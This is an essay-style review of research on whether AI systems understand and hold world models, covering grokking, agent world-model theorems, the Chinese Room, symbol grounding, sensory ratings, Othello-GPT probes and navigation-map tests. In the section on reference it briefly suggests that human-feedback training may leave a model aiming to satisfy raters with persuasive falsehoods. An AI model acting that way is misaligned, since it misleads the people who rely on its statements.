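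Even so, Freeborn's account requires less than Woodward's. Someone with a barometer can predict storms in many towns and seasons, because air pressure regularly falls before a storm. She would meet Freeborn's conditions for some understanding of when storms come. But if she thinks pushing the needle down would cause a storm, she gets Woodward's most important question wrong. Freeborn deliberately leaves causes out and suggests that a stronger version of the account could include them.

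### The orbit of Mars and the remainders of 113

Freeborn built two systems that take a date and predict where Mars will appear in the sky. The data came from the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe and included 12 positions of Mars from times when it was opposite the Sun. The simpler system fits one curve to the planet's longitude over time and another to its latitude. It reproduced Brahe's positions and captured some real patterns, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but no part of it represents an orbit.

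The other system must base its predictions on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and training can adjust only a few numbers, such as the ellipse's size, direction and eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle, which has an eccentricity of 0). It arrived at an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days. The modern figures are about 0.093 and 687 days.

By Freeborn's standard the second system understands more, because it derives the apparent motion from a compact model of the real motion. He admits that he built in much of Kepler's insight, but replies that Kepler didn't search every possible curve either. This reply gives the system too much credit, because Kepler settled on the ellipse after other shapes had failed, while the system only measured an ellipse it was given. The example better supports another of Freeborn's points, that a designer's choice of inputs and outputs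 can determine how much a system can understand.

In Freeborn's other example, nobody gave the network the answer. Its task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 110 and 5, the sum is 115 and the remainder is 2. Freeborn trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as a system that had memorised its answers would. Then, after a long period of training without apparent progress, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

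Memorisation can't explain the jump, which suggests that the network had found a rule. Freeborn also found that the scores it gave to each possible answer followed a few simple wave patterns, as they should if the network responds only to the sum of the two numbers. Earlier researchers had found that a similar network adds by rotation, much like turning the hand of a 113-hour clock 110 places and then 5 more, which leaves it at 2.

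This is a much better example of understanding than the orbit of Mars. It also shows how much the choice of test matters, since testing only on the training pairs would have given nearly the same score before and after the jump. But the network's understanding is very limited, and nothing suggests that it could find remainders after division by 114.

### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

In the remainder example, one rule covers every case, which Freeborn thinks is unusual. According to his *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis*, neural networks often have real understanding, but it usually falls short of the scientific ideal of explaining a wide range of things with a few explicit principles.

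He describes several ways in which it falls short. A network's internal variables usually don't match the natural variables of the subject, such as a planet's mass and its distance. It tends to have many local rules instead of a few general ones, and a tiny change in the input can switch it to another rule and produce a very different answer. Some of its rules hold only in the training data. It may also mix several factors so thoroughly that it can't reuse one without the others.

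In a 2018 experiment, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to repeat even numbers. It could repeat new even numbers close to those it had seen, but gave nonsense for odd ones. Freeborn also cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues of how language models do arithmetic. The models relied on a collection of partial rules, rather than memorised answers or the general method.

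Freeborn explains what is wrong with a patchwork using an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part of it lends no support to the others. Unlike Newton's laws, the thousand separate rules of thumb in the previous section are monstrous. This gives a clearer way to distinguish Wentworth's bag of map pieces from a map. Whether a discovery about one piece changes what the system concludes about the rest matters more than the size of the pieces.

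Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because training reaches them easily and then does little to replace them. A large network is flexible enough to fit even random labels, so many different solutions will fit its data. Training improves the network in small steps, which often produce a set of shortcuts before a general rule. Once the shortcuts work well enough, the remaining errors are too small to change the network further. The remainder network kept changing because Freeborn's training method also penalised large internal numbers, which favoured simple solutions. Without that penalty, he reports, such a network goes on memorising indefinitely.

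The explanation is plausible, but the hypothesis is hard to test because it allows for exceptions, and Freeborn's own examples include networks that did find a unified rule. Those examples are small and tidy, while his evidence of patchworks comes mostly from other people's studies of messier tasks. He doesn't try to settle the matter for language models, because he thinks researchers should ask whether a model understands language before asking whether this gives it an understanding of the world. He also doubts that people are so different. A physicist, for example, catches a ball by feel, without using Newton's laws, and would probably miss it on the Moon.

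Grokking is relevant to Wentworth's impression that language models were becoming consistent too slowly. If larger systems ever unify their knowledge in a similar jump, their earlier rate of progress would not reliably predict when the jump will happen.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Freeborn holds that understanding requires a model as well as an ability, but some abilities may already require a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks, anyone who can see its choices can use them to work out an approximately accurate model of its surroundings.

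The theorem covers a simple kind of world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action, and they never change. The agent has at least two possible actions, can eventually get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random.

The agent's goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Even the best possible agent sometimes fails through bad luck, so Richens and colleagues measure other agents against it. An agent with a failure rate of δ has at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success on every goal of depth n or less. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this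 agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the estimate that an observer gets from the agent's choices. The theorem states that, for n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 for goals of depth 21 and about 0.015 for goals of depth 2,001. If δ is 0.9, the error at depth 2,001 is still below 0.05. An agent that handles very long goals must therefore make choices that closely reflect the probabilities, even if it often fails.

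To see how choices can reveal a probability, suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure offers the robot a bet on ten pushes. The robot can press a green button, and then it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a red button, and then it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The observer asks which button it would press for each value of k:

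| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A good robot switches from red to green when k reaches 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7 out of 10. If the door opened only 20% of the time, the robot would switch at 2. The observer doesn't have to see the door or look inside the robot. A robot with a failure rate of 10% would have to switch at the same point, because pressing red at 7 would cut its chance of success from 62% to 38%, a much bigger loss than 10%. The bet has a depth of 21, with one step for the button and two for each push (reaching the door and getting the result).

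This narrows the dispute between ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding. Someone with an ability-based account can test the robot on its choices without mentioning its insides. If it does well on enough bets, the figure that someone with a model-based account was hoping to find can be worked out from those choices. For abilities this broad, the two accounts will often agree about which systems understand.

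They won't always agree, because the theorem requires only that an observer could work out a world model from the agent's choices, and Block's machine would meet that requirement. Suppose someone wrote down the right button for every bet and gave the list to a robot that only looks things up. The observer could recover the 70% from this robot as easily as from one that had estimated how often the door opens and done the calculation. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether an agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. Anyone who denies that the robot with the list understands doors must look for something more in the agent, such as the compression that Freeborn requires.

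The conditions are stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The observer's method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves open

An agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still know nothing about rare events. With δ at 0.1 and goals of depth 2,001, the error bound for an event with a probability of one in a thousand is slightly more than one in a thousand. The agent might therefore act as if the event were impossible, which could matter a great deal if the event is an explosion.

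The agent may also not know some causes. If smoke and flames always appear at the same moment, it can predict both without knowing which produces the other. Its choices reflect what its own actions would lead to, which covers some of Woodward's questions, but they don't reflect what would happen if someone removed the smoke and left the flames. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to the world takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world.

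Short-sighted agents don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at goals concerning only the very next state, an observer can learn nothing about the size of any probability from its choices. A robot whose only goal is to open a door in its next step has to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling, but it will push whether the chances are 70% for pushing and 20% for pulling, or 7% and 2%.

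Real agents rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The result seems to hold even for an agent to which every state looks the same, because the goals concern the hidden states themselves and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice between two bets and then acts at random until the bet is settled. Cifuentes points out that if the goals instead concerned what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, obtain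 a model of the observations themselves, for agents that can repeatedly start again. Such a model predicts what the agent will see next, which may be much less than knowing the hidden states.

For the demanding view, the most important gap concerns coherence. Estimates that are all close to the truth can't contradict one another by much, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions for the whole world would have a nearly coherent model of it. But Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 100% on goals of every length, at least if it chooses without randomness and considers only its present state and its goal. For example, a weakness that reduces the chance of success by 1% each time it matters will reduce it by about 63% if a goal makes it matter 100 times.

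This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose theorem sets a maximum depth. But it means that an agent's competence is likely to be uneven, and Lu and colleagues propose checking its model one piece at a time. On a shopping website, for instance, success may depend on logging in and submitting the order correctly, and it hardly matters if the agent is wrong about pages it never visits. Their method uses bets much like those about the door to test whether the agent's choices fit the true probability for a single step. The tester must already know that probability, so the method can confirm that a piece of the agent's model is accurate but can't be used to learn from an agent that knows more than the tester.

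## Whether understanding needs contact with the world

Some philosophers think a system could have the right abilities and the right internal model and still understand nothing. It might answer every question about coconuts, using an internal model that fits the facts about them, without meaning anything by the word "coconut". They think symbols get their meaning from some kind of contact with the world, which a computer that handles only symbols lacks.

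### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass him messages in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shape, follows the steps in the book and passes back other characters. These are sensible replies, so he seems to the people outside to understand Chinese.

Searle's argument has three premises. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes. The man does the same without understanding Chinese. If following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either.

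Critics usually reject the last premise. According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that also includes the book and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

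This answer assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding his calculations produced, which is the point in dispute. The example also relies on intuitions about a man with a book, which are a poor guide to real systems. The language model GPT-3 has more than 100 billion adjustable numbers and needs roughly one multiplication for each to produce a single token. At one multiplication a second, the man would take more than 3,000 years per token. Chen and colleagues suggest that the intuition also comes from how different the man's experience would be from a Chinese speaker's. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance is weak evidence about the system, but it doesn't settle whether the system understands anything.

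### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the narrower problem of how symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. This is the *symbol grounding problem*. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to other strings. Harnad's premises are that symbols can't get all their meaning from other symbols, and that the AI systems of the time had only symbols to work with.

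His solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system could store likenesses of horses, learn which features distinguish horses from other things, and connect the word "horse" to both. It could then learn "zebra" from a description that mentions horses and stripes. *Language writ large* (2025) applies the same standard to language models and argues that they have no such connection to the senses, and that part of their success may come from constraints built into human language.

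Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad's solution only connects one representation to another. If the word "horse" gets its meaning from a stored likeness of a horse, something still has to explain why the likeness is about horses. They add that language models have the same problem, even though these models work with lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of symbols.

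The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns only from text, as a language model does, can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language, and such a system has no access to those intentions. They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the castaways, though it has never seen a coconut or anything else above the water. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example if the other castaway asked it how to build a coconut catapult.

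As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, language models often give plausible answers to questions like that. The comparison is a little unfair to Bender and Koller, because their octopus had overheard only two people, while language models learn from hundreds of billions of words, including text about catapults. But the models' answers do undermine the inference, which critics reject, that a system that learns only from text learns nothing about what the text describes. Bender and Koller can still reply that the model's instructions have no meaning because the model doesn't intend to communicate anything. Their argument then depends on their definition of meaning rather than on the model making mistakes.

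### Meaning from a word's place among other words

Another reply rejects Harnad's premise that symbols can't get all their meaning from other symbols. The reply seems right for a word like "and". Someone who knows that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that A and B each follow from "A and B", knows everything about what "and" means. Some philosophers extend the idea to other words. They hold that the meaning of "larger" comes mostly from the inferences it allows, such as concluding that a horse is larger than a mouse because a horse is larger than a dog and a dog is larger than a mouse.

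Text also preserves a surprising amount of the structure of what it describes. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names and the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen uses to display each one. GPT-3 then estimated the amounts for other colour names fairly well.

But structure alone doesn't determine what words refer to. Suppose someone moved every colour name a third of the way round the colour circle, so that "red" now applied to green things, "green" to blue things and "blue" to red things. "Red" would still be closer to "orange" than to "green", because all the names would have moved together. The sentence "blood is red" would rule out this arrangement only if "blood" already referred to blood. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that at least some words need a more direct connection to the world.

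### Reference inherited from people

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can get this connection to the world from the people who wrote the text. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any. Their words refer to it because the speakers learned them from others, in a chain that goes back to people who handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is another link in that chain.

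The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* retells an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling through sand leaves a trail that happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of Churchill, since it knows nothing about him. Whether or not a language model knows anything about Churchill, it differs from the ant in one respect, because a causal chain connects Churchill himself to what the model writes about him.

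Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a representation must be able to be wrong, which a causal chain alone doesn't ensure. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire, so it doesn't represent it. Some nerve cells have the function of detecting edges, because evolution selected them for it, so firing when no edge is there is a mistake. A model that only predicts text can be wrong about the next word, but it is less clear that it can be wrong about uranium. However, developers usually train models further on human feedback. People rank answers, partly by how truthful they are, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement about uranium is a mistake about uranium.

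This step is doubtful, because the people who rank the answers can reward only what seems true to them. A persuasive falsehood would earn the same reward, so the model's function may be to satisfy the raters. The argument is stronger when the reward depends on a fact, as when a developer trains a model to write programs and rewards only those that run correctly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine devices that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do, and a neural network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model does.

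*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) calls any reference in language models derivative, because it comes from what people do in the world. That seems right, but it isn't much of a criticism, since most people have never handled uranium and their references to it are derivative too. The difference is that people have dealt directly with at least some of the things they talk about, while everything a text-only model has learned is secondhand.

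Reference also requires much less than understanding. The boy whose house burned down can refer to the wiring just by repeating what his father told him. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière are reluctant to say whether language models understand language, although they credit some models with reference.

### Thinking without senses

The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen thinks genuine understanding requires more than reference; it also requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. She told the Harvard Gazette that when someone says it's raining, people assume the speaker has felt rain on her skin.

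Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reduces arguments of this kind to two premises, that language models have no senses and that genuine thought requires senses. He rejects the second. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses and can't form mental images. He argues that it could still prove that there are infinitely many primes and wonder what causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp what red, loud or painful means, or what it is to dance. It also could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. If it could read and write, it could pick up Obama's name from other people, as everyone else does, but its grasp of red would still be incomplete.

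Chalmers thinks a pure thinker is possible mainly because people can conceive of one and none of the theories he considers gives a good reason to rule it out. He admits that this is far from conclusive. He also thinks that a human born without working senses would very likely never learn to think. But that is a claim about how human minds develop, and it's hard to see why understanding a proof about prime numbers should depend on ever having had a sense such as smell.

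Chalmers also doubts that sensory experience would help an ideal reasoner answer questions. Philosophers often discuss Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves, she sees red for the first time. Chalmers grants that she gains a new experience and a new concept, but he isn't sure that she can answer any question she couldn't answer before, if she reasons perfectly. She does gain the ability to tell by looking that a tomato is ripe. On an ability-based account of understanding, that is some progress, though not much for someone who already knew all of colour science.

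### What blind people know about colour

People born blind are in a position a little like Mary's. John Locke thought that they could learn that marigolds are yellow without understanding colour, and might take yellow to be a texture. Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this by asking sighted people and people born blind about the colours of objects (summarised by the National Eye Institute, 2021). The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow. But they agreed with the sighted participants that two bananas probably have the same colour while two cars may well not, and they gave similar reasons. They lacked some of the facts about colour but had much of the understanding, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke expected.

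Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, according to the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites evidence that blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgements of how similar words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" are. It also cites a study of brain activity in which blind people responded differently to "rainbow" than to "freedom", so they don't seem to treat "rainbow" as another abstract word. Their response to "rain", which they can feel, differed from both.

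Blind people's knowledge has gaps, and *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes two of them. In one experiment, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another, most of the blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. A preregistered study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), also found the biggest differences between blind and sighted people for animals.

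People can learn a lot about colour without seeing it. That doesn't show that language alone is enough for understanding, because blind people can touch, hear and move around. Text-only language models are a more extreme test.

### How language models rate words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. They compared the ratings with those of more than 4,000 people from two earlier surveys. Seven scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six covered the senses, including how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five covered parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

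For each scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people any less than people agree with each other. The counts below are of the scales on which they found no evidence that it did:

| Scales | GPT-4 | The other three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Parts of the body | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-4 had learned from pictures as well as text, and its biggest improvements over the text-only GPT-3.5 were on the scales related to vision. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reported that the correlation with average human ratings of how visual a word is rose from 0.27 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The pictures may have helped, as Xu and colleagues think, but GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. GPT-4 also matched people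 on taste, which pictures don't contain. Gemini had learned from pictures too, but it didn't match people on any of the senses.

The models' poor results may be partly due to how they use what they have learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improves its other ratings. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, 2025) ask how much sensory information language already contains. If it contains a lot, a model could learn that information without senses.

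Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including the much newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, the best had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated limit of 0.87 set by how consistently people answer. The models still matched people least well on sensory ratings. The gap was much larger when the models had to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. On how often each type of answer, such as feelings or word associations, came up for each noun, no model's average correlation with people was above about 0.38, against a limit of 0.97. Models tended to give more word associations and fewer feelings than people, who might respond to "art" with awe or a favourite concert. Larger models did better at rating but not at listing.

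Like the blind participants who could name the colour of a carrot but didn't sort by colour, the models have much of the information but don't use it unless asked. Still, what comes to mind first is a weak test of understanding, because a cook and a chemist would list very different things for "salt" even though both understand it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that as AI systems become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one system learns from text and another from pictures. They suggested that this happens because both are learning about the same world. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. If the hypothesis is right, systems that learn from text and systems that learn from pictures develop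 much the same model of the world.

Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models represent the same things as similar, using a set of pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar, and the ten whose captions a language model represented as most similar. Then they counted how many were on both lists. Better language models had more overlap with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

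Other results suggest the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an earlier comparison of 12 language models with 14 vision models, which found that the larger models had more similar representations. Qiu (2025) reports that predicting text alone can produce concepts with a human-like structure, which match people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick argues that if researchers can't measure any difference between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to how well those systems model the mind.

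But systems can become more alike without getting closer to the truth. Chlapanis and colleagues found that the language models' lists were much more similar to one another than to people's lists, and suggest that overlapping training data may partly explain this. The overlap between text and pictures could have a similar cause, since people both wrote the captions and chose what to photograph. Even a perfect match between a language model and a vision model wouldn't by itself make the word "red" refer to red, for the same reason that the colour circle doesn't.

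### Causal links, experience and tests

People who say that AI systems lack grounding may mean that nothing in the world causes the systems' words in the right way, that the systems have no sensory experience, or that they can't test their claims by acting. Systems in use today differ on these:

| System | Causal link to the world | Sensory experience | Tests claims by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Yes, through people's writing | No clear sign of it | No |
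| Image-reading model | Yes, also through cameras | Unknown | No |
| Tool-using model | Yes, also through its tools | Unknown | Yes, where its tools allow |
| Robot | Yes, also through its own sensors | Unknown | Yes, physically |

An image-reading model has a shorter causal link to a strawberry than a text-only model does, but it is much less clear whether it experiences anything. Chalmers points out that pictures and text both reach a model as sequences of numbers and are processed in similar ways, so it is puzzling that only one should bring sensory experience. He leans towards the view that a text-only model could also count as sensing if it handles written versions of pictures well enough. Neither kind of input lets a model test anything, such as whether smoke stops when someone puts out the flames.

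Tools can give a model some contact with the world. A model that writes a program, runs it and corrects it after an error message has tested a claim about what the program does. The amount of contact depends on the tool, since a search engine mostly returns what other people have written, while a thermometer returns a measurement. Running a model doesn't normally change its adjustable numbers, so unless its developers train it on the result, it can use that result only while it has a record of it.

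Robots can test claims about physical objects by moving them. In 1980, Searle imagined his Chinese room inside a robot, with some of the Chinese characters coming from a camera and others controlling the robot's limbs, and said that the man in the room would still only be manipulating symbols. That is true of the man, but the robot as a whole would have a causal link to the objects it handled and could find out whether it was wrong about them. If the robot still lacked something needed for understanding, the obvious candidate would be experience.

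The causal link seems necessary for understanding a particular thing, as opposed to something exactly like it, but almost any system can have such a link. Experience matters mainly for subjects like grief or the look of red. Testing helps a system gain understanding and correct it, but a physicist who gives up her laboratory still understands physics. Testing also doesn't require changing anything. Astronomers can't move stars, so they test their theories by choosing where to point a telescope, and an AI system that could request observations could do the same.

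## What experiments show about the world models of AI systems

One of the two main ways to find out whether a neural network has a world model is to look inside it. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and researchers can train a small separate program, called a *probe*, to predict some fact about the world from those numbers alone. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the information was in the network. The network might not be using it, though, so researchers also alter the activations and check whether the network's answers change to match.

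The other way is to look only at the network's answers and check whether they all fit one model. If the network's directions imply that two parallel streets cross, they don't come from an accurate map. Someone with a model-based account of understanding will prefer the first method, and someone with an ability-based account will prefer the second. The two methods have sometimes led to different conclusions about the same network.

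### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a record of who played where doesn't directly show which squares are black.

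Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves, such as "E3, D3, C5". They gave it no rules or description of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data that excluded games opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

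They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best were wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the probes were not simply computing the board state themselves.

Next, Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions that can arise in a real game, the network wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. Across another 1,000 positions that can never arise, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The impossible positions are the better evidence, because the network can't have learned their legal moves from any game in its training data.

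Only fairly complex probes had worked, and the simplest kind was wrong more than 20% of the time, so it was still possible that the model represented the board only in a scrambled form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that simple probes could read almost every square when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white". This makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in those terms.

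Li later compared the network to a crow that listens to people calling out Othello moves and begins to call out legal ones itself. Someone finds seeds near its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the board. When that person rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It would be hard to argue that such a crow was only repeating sounds.

However, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that the network seems to use its board less near the end of a game, when few squares are empty and shortcuts may work just as well. Other researchers found that it updates the board partly through narrow rules, including one that applies only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. So a network can have a single, usable model of its world and still maintain it with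 the sort of patchwork that the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis describes.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Checking whether a network's next move is legal is a weak test of whether it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

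Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests of whether a network has a coherent map of a city. To pass the first, *compression*, the network must treat two routes to the same corner alike, because the same onward journeys are possible from there. To pass the second, *distinction*, it must identify onward journeys that are possible after one route but not after another that leads to a different corner.

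They tried both on networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan, using real taxi pickups and dropoffs and a map with 4,580 intersections. Each network saw a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that allowed for traffic, and another from 91 million random wanderings. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they gave for new journeys were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. They did much worse on the new tests:

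| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current corner | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Adjusted for traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random wanderings | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The compression test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 onward journeys for each pair of routes, and the network failed if it accepted even one of them after one route but not after the other. A network that was inconsistent on only 2.3% of onward journeys would therefore fail about half the time, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that half the map is wrong.

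Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of the wandering network's routes, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then took correct routes, added random errors at the network's own error rate, and drew a map from those. This second map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random errors by a system with an accurate map. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the network was in effect rebuilding the map at every turn.

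The bad maps made the networks' routes less reliable when there were detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being swapped for another legal one, to simulate a detour, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell below 10%. The wandering network, which had the most coherent map, still gave valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours.

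This looks a lot like Wentworth's bag of map pieces, but it also shows that the same type of network can come much closer to a map. It isn't clear what made the difference, because the wandering network had far more parameters and was trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route network, and those routes went through parts of the city in orders that no sensible driver would choose.

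Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games scored 98% on compression, so its behaviour fitted a single board almost perfectly. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games scored 0%, and a few unexpected moves derailed it. Yet Li and colleagues' probes could read its board with an error rate of about 9%, much better than for an untrained network. A probe can evidently find much of a world model in a network whose behaviour is badly inconsistent. The championship network was trained on only about 112,000 games, so both the amount and the kind of data may explain its failure.

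### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Someone who understands mechanics can use it on new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test. They trained a network on one task, gave it a few examples of a related task, and looked at what sort of rule it learned. If a network has already learned Newton's mechanics, it should need very few examples to learn to calculate forces.

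Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures fit, and 1 is the maximum). They then trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it estimated the rest poorly.

To find out what law the network was following, the researchers trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities,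 it found Newton's law every time.

The test across many solar systems is harder than it looks. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path gives almost no information about that mass, since a light planet and a heavier one that start in the same place at the same speed follow practically the same path round the sun. The force therefore can't be calculated from the path alone. The comparison model avoided this problem because it was given the masses. But the missing masses can't fully explain the network's results, since three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

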